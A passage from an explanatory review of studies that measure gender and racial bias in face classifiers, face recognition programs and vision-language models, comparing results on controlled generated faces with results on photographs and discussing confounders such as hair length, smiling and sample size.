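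Five people labelled each face for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and realism. The researchers treated these labels as the correct answers even when they differed from what the generator was meant to produce, such as when a face meant to show a woman looked like a man. They removed unrealistic and ambiguous faces, as well as those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 images.

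On these faces, skin tone made no consistent difference to the classifiers' errors. Both classifiers made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired women. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects on errors in a regression that included all the labelled attributes, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

The two tests suggest different changes to the training data. Someone who saw only the results for the portraits might add more darker-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. They also recommend adding more children and teenagers, because the classifiers did badly on young faces too.

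### How hair length can look like skin tone

Hair length can produce a skin tone gap in the portraits because the darker-skinned women more often had short hair. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, re-examined the same politicians using 1,204 portraits they collected themselves. They labelled 72% of the darker-skinned women and 46% of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired.

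Suppose a classifier ignores skin tone but gets 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women wrong. Its error rates will be

darker-skinned women: 0.72 × 20% + 0.28 × 2% = 15.0%

lighter-skinned women: 0.46 × 20% + 0.54 × 2% = 10.3%

The portraits would then show a gap of 4.7 points between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women, although recolouring anyone's skin would change nothing. For any classifier that ignores skin tone,

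gap = (0.72 − 0.46) × (error rate for short hair − error rate for long hair).

The formula also limits how much hair length can explain. Muthukumar and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, tested the company's service as it stood in August 2018. It was right about 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women, a gap of 16 points. For hair length alone to produce that gap, the error rate would have to be about 62 points higher for short hair than for long hair. The actual differences were much smaller:

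| Accuracy of IBM's service (%) | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75 | 90 |
| Long hair | 92 | 99.5 |

Accuracy was lower for darker-skinned women at both hair lengths. These figures imply that it would rise from about 80% to 84% if darker-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as lighter-skinned women, for whom accuracy was 95%. Hair length would then account for less than a third of the gap. This calculation is approximate, since the figures in the table imply overall accuracies about three percentage points below those the study reports. A finer measure of hair length might also explain more of the gap. Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair in the portraits, so their cutoff for short hair must have been shorter than the one used in the table.

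Muthukumar and colleagues also tested the effect of skin tone directly by recolouring the photographs. Lightening the skin of the darker-skinned women usually changed the service's score very little. With the more realistic of two recolouring methods, lightening corrected the service's classification of nine of 212 women. The researchers call this effect minimal, but the service had misclassified only about 37 of these women to begin with, so lightening corrected roughly a quarter of its errors. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women led to only two new errors. Skin tone seems to have contributed to some of the errors on darker-skinned women, but it does not explain most of them.

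To test the role of hair, the researchers trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude it. One correctly classified 66% of the darker-skinned women and 81% of the lighter-skinned women. Another had a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points, depending on its settings. These results show that a similar gap can arise when no hair is visible, but they cannot establish how much IBM's service relied on hair, because the classifiers differ from that service.

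Muthukumar and colleagues suspect that face shape and makeup account for much of the rest. They found that the smallest part of each picture that was enough for a classifier to recognise a woman usually included the lips, eyes and cheeks. This is suggestive, but it does not measure how much of the gap these features cause. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) similarly attributes face recognition programs' lower accuracy on women to hairstyles, makeup and face shape.

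### What the grids could not test

Balakrishnan and colleagues did not retest the commercial services from *Gender Shades*, because companies can change their products without notice and they wanted other researchers to be able to repeat the experiment. They also considered their own classifiers similar enough to the commercial ones, because both made the same pattern of errors on the portraits. But two systems can make the same pattern of errors for different reasons, and the recolouring test suggests that skin tone had at least some effect on IBM's service.

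The grids may also have missed differences in face shape. The faces in each grid varied in skin tone but were otherwise kept as similar as possible, and StyleGAN2 tended to produce White-looking faces because of the photographs it was trained on. The darker-skinned faces may therefore have had few of the features common among politicians from Rwanda or Senegal. A classifier unaffected by skin tone could still have a racial gap if it did badly on African women whose faces differ from those in its training data.

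Some of the edits also changed more than the researchers intended. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. A beard makes a man easier to classify, which may be why long hair did not raise the error rate for men. The researchers had labels for facial hair, so their regression could adjust for it. The generator also added earrings, but these were not labelled, so the regression could not adjust for them. The earrings could have made darker-skinned women easier to classify and hidden a real effect of darker skin.

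### Racial gaps in face recognition

A racial gap can remain even when the faces are controlled. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, applied a similar method to face recognition programs. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, showing a man and a woman from each of three groups (Black, East Asian and White). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version to produce 10,200 faces, which they combined into 48,000 pairs.

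The people in the generated images do not exist, so there is no record of which pairs show the same person. Nine annotators judged each pair instead. The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five, and used the result as the correct answer. They then counted how often each program failed to match two pictures of the same person and how often it matched pictures of two different people.

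All three programs tested had the lowest error rates for White faces. The group with the highest error rate depended on the program and on what had changed in the picture. When the pose changed, one program did much worse on Black women than on any other group. When the age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting affected the groups more evenly.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones on skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues changed skin tone and tested how a classifier labeled a person's gender, whereas Liang and colleagues changed a face's apparent race and tested whether a program could tell individuals apart. Skin tone might have no effect on how a program classifies gender, even if the program is poor at distinguishing the faces of Black women.

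The generator could have contributed to the gap. For example, if it gave the Black faces less variety, two faces meant to show different people would be harder to tell apart. Annotators found the intended matches and mismatches about equally convincing in every group, which is some evidence against this. But people tend to recognise faces from their own group more easily, and the researchers could not ensure that the annotators came from different parts of the world. The researchers also did not run the programs on photographs for comparison, so the study does not show whether photographs would overstate or understate these gaps.

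### Smiling, age and race in CLIP

Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, tested CLIP on a larger set of the same generated faces. The set, which they named CausalFace, has 18,000 images, with 30 versions of each of 600 artificial people. For comparison, they used 38,744 photographs from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace, all of people aged 20 or over who were labelled Asian, Black or White.

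They compared each face with texts containing adjectives that psychologists use to study first impressions. "Friendly", for example, is a sign of warmth. Other adjectives concerned competence, social and economic success, and political beliefs. The score for a face and an adjective was

Δ = similarity to "a photo of a friendly person" − similarity to "a photo of a person".

The subtraction is necessary because the groups differ even when the text has no adjective. CLIP placed the plain text closest to images of Asian women and furthest from images of Black men.

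The researchers then measured how much Δ changed between pairs of CausalFace images that differed in only one attribute. Expression changed it more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age. Δ varied even more between different faces from the same race and gender group. The ranking partly depends on how far the researchers moved each attribute. The expressions ranged from a frown to a broad smile, and a narrower range would probably have had a smaller effect. Expression still clearly matters, and neither FairFace nor UTKFace has labels for it.

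In the photograph collections that Balakrishnan and colleagues examined, men were more likely to smile than women. Smiling generally moved CLIP's scores towards positive words, so men in such photographs could get more positive scores than women even if gender itself had no effect.

Mixed expressions could also hide a gap between groups. CLIP linked Black women to competence less than any other group when they had the least smiling expression, and more than any other group when they had the broadest smile. Averaging over all expressions would largely cancel these two differences.

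Age patterns were much clearer in CausalFace than in FairFace and UTKFace. In CausalFace, CLIP's association of Black women with warmth fell from youth to middle age and then rose, while its association of White women with warmth rose and then fell. Its association of both groups with competence declined with age, more steeply for Black women. On a chart of positive and negative words about social and economic success, the race and gender groups formed mostly separate clusters in CausalFace but overlapped in the photographs.

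Hausladen and colleagues think uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose blurred the patterns in the photographs. Random differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they should mostly average out in large collections. With six groups and ten age levels, FairFace would have about 650 photographs per combination on average, although the oldest groups are probably much smaller. Differences that correlate with race, gender or age would not average out. Wrong age labels could also blur the patterns.

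Another possibility is that faces within each generated group resemble one another more than faces within real groups do. Every group in CausalFace comes from the same 100 starting faces, and the images in the age comparison share one expression, lighting condition and pose. This could make the clusters tighter even if CLIP responded no more strongly to race or gender than it does in photographs. The clear patterns in CausalFace are good evidence of how CLIP responds to those faces, but weaker evidence that an equally strong response to real people was obscured in the photographs.

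The researchers checked whether the generated faces gave unusual results overall. CausalFace was similar to the photograph collections on six standard measures, including MaxSkew. This is some reassurance about realism, but a tester who reported only MaxSkew would have missed the differences between the collections. The study covers one version of CLIP, and the researchers found but did not adjust for small differences in brightness between groups in CausalFace.

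### Whether results carry over to photographs

Results from generated images are more useful if they also hold for photographs. In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with pictures of two people side by side. A model had to choose between the two, for example by saying whom to hire as a cook. Most of the pictures came from the image generator Flux. As a check, the researchers also paired photographs of Black, White, East Asian, Hispanic and Indian people cooking or programming, from the PATA collection.

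Five models were given the same questions about photographs and generated pictures of the same groups and activities. For most groups, each model's choices were similar for both kinds of image. For example, LLaVA-1.6 strongly favoured Hispanic people in both, and Llama 3.2 seldom chose Black people in either. The main exceptions were LLaVA-1.6 on cooking and GPT-5.2 on programming.

This agreement is encouraging, but the two sets of pictures may share confounders. Raj and colleagues let clothing, lighting and background vary because they thought tighter control would make the pictures less realistic. A generator trained on photographs can reproduce the links between race and clothing found in them. A model that responds only to clothing would then appear to favour the same racial groups in both sets.

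The same study repeated its cooking test with 100 pairs from another generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and found broadly similar patterns. But 100 pairs show only 200 people, divided among many nationalities, occupations, religions and physical traits, so some of the results must depend on very few pictures.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, checked a different kind of result against photographs. They generated over 800 pictures of workers whose gender a viewer could not tell, such as people seen from behind or in full protective gear. When four VLMs had to guess the workers' gender, they called every firefighter male and called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of the pictures.

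The researchers also measured whether a model's internal description of a picture was closer to male or female words at each successive layer, or stage of processing. They compared the results for photographs and generated pictures of construction workers and nurses in one model, Qwen2-VL, with ten images per condition. The layer-by-layer results for the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.90 for construction workers (p = 0.006) and 0.64 for nurses (p = 0.122). The photographs of nurses also included doctors, who wear similar scrubs.

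Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the weaker result for nurses to the small number of images. More images would make the curves more reliable but would not add points to the correlation, since both p-values fit a correlation over seven points, presumably seven layers. A correlation also compares only the shapes of the curves. If the model's internal lean were twice as strong for generated pictures at every layer, the correlation would still be perfect. The check therefore gives some evidence that the model processes the two kinds of picture similarly, but does not show that the amount of bias is the same.

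In another of their experiments, changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the internal lean towards female words. If a generator put nurses in pink scrubs more often than real hospitals do, its pictures could exaggerate the association between nurses and women.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) found that models can react differently to photographs and generated pictures even when the captions are the same. Users can show a vision-language model a few captioned pictures as examples before asking it to describe a new one. In this experiment, the examples showed either only men or only women. The researchers replaced the example photographs with pictures that Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.5 had generated from the same captions, but the models still had to describe photographs from COCO.

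With generated examples, most models mentioned gender less often in their descriptions, while an automatic measure of caption quality hardly changed. Among descriptions that did mention gender, the difference between how often the models got it wrong for men and for women shrank in 24 of 32 comparisons. The comparisons covered four models, two generators, two sets of examples and two numbers of examples. The largest improvement was for Phi-3.5-vision, where the difference fell from 2.53 to 1.63 percentage points.

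Most of the other changes were much smaller. With 1,065 photographs of each gender, one wrong description changes an error rate by about 0.1 points. The drop in how often models mention gender is more noticeable. Neither result shows that a model would seem less biased when tested on generated pictures, because only the examples changed. The generated examples may also have lacked details that the photographs showed but the captions didn't mention, so their content could matter more than how they were made.

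Results can also differ between two collections of photographs. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia report that the direction of gender bias in three of six models was different on COCO than on another collection, DCI. However, the DCI test had only 119 pictures of each gender, so a single error changes a rate by 0.84 percentage points, which was exactly the size of the DCI gap for all three models. A difference between results on photographs and on generated images means little unless two sets of photographs are also compared, because they might differ just as much.

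### What a decisive comparison would need

*Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a study of generated datasets for face recognition, says the main weakness of earlier work is too little testing. Researchers who propose generated benchmarks have seldom run several models on them and compared the results with those from established photograph benchmarks. The study also describes generated datasets for measuring bias as an area for future research.

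Testing more models would not be enough, because most existing comparisons change two things at once. The photographs are real and uncontrolled, while the generated images are artificial and controlled. If the results differ, either property could be responsible. A complete comparison would include all four combinations:

| | Other features vary between groups | Other features stay fixed as far as possible |
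|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Parliamentarian portraits, FairFace, UTKFace and PATA | Portraits with recoloured skin |
| Generated images | Flux pictures of cooks and programmers | Grids of eight faces and CausalFace |

Existing studies cover all four combinations of photographed or generated images with controlled or uncontrolled content, but they use different models and questions. Testing the same models on all four, with the same questions and groups, would separate the effect of controlling the images from the effect of generating them. Controlled photographs are the hardest to obtain. Recolouring works for skin tone, but comparing men and women would require staged photographs of many people in the same clothes and settings.

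The grids of eight faces allow an easier test. Balakrishnan and colleagues have error rates for every combination of gender, skin tone and hair length in their generated faces. Weighting these rates by how common each combination is among the parliamentarians gives a predicted gap for the portraits. If hair length explains the gap, the prediction should be close to the measured gap. If the prediction is too small, either the portraits differ in some other way that affects the classifiers, such as face shape, or the classifiers perform differently on generated faces.

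Another test would use models with a known bias. Researchers could raise a model's rate of "yes" answers by 5 percentage points whenever the person looks like a woman, whatever the setting. They could then check which images let them measure the 5-point change correctly, and whether the same images also let them detect the change in a second model, altered to respond to kitchens instead of women. The true bias of models in ordinary use is unknown, so agreement between results from photographs and generated images cannot show that either is right.

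The same annotators should label both sets of images, since a difference in labelling could otherwise look like a difference between real and generated people. The comparison should also use several generators and several photograph collections. Chen and colleagues found that changing the image editor could reverse a gender gap, and two photograph collections, FACET and FHIBE, gave opposite results on skin tone.

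It would also need many more images than the existing checks. For a yes-or-no question with about half the answers "yes", the standard error of the difference between the gap in photographs and the gap in generated images is about 1/√n, where n is the number of images of each gender in each collection. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points, at the usual 5% significance level, requires

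n ≈ (2.8 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 8,700.

Three points is a reasonable target because the gaps Hirota and colleagues measured on COCO were about that size. Using many questions or counterfactual pairs could considerably reduce the number of images needed, but ten images per condition would be enough to detect only very large differences.
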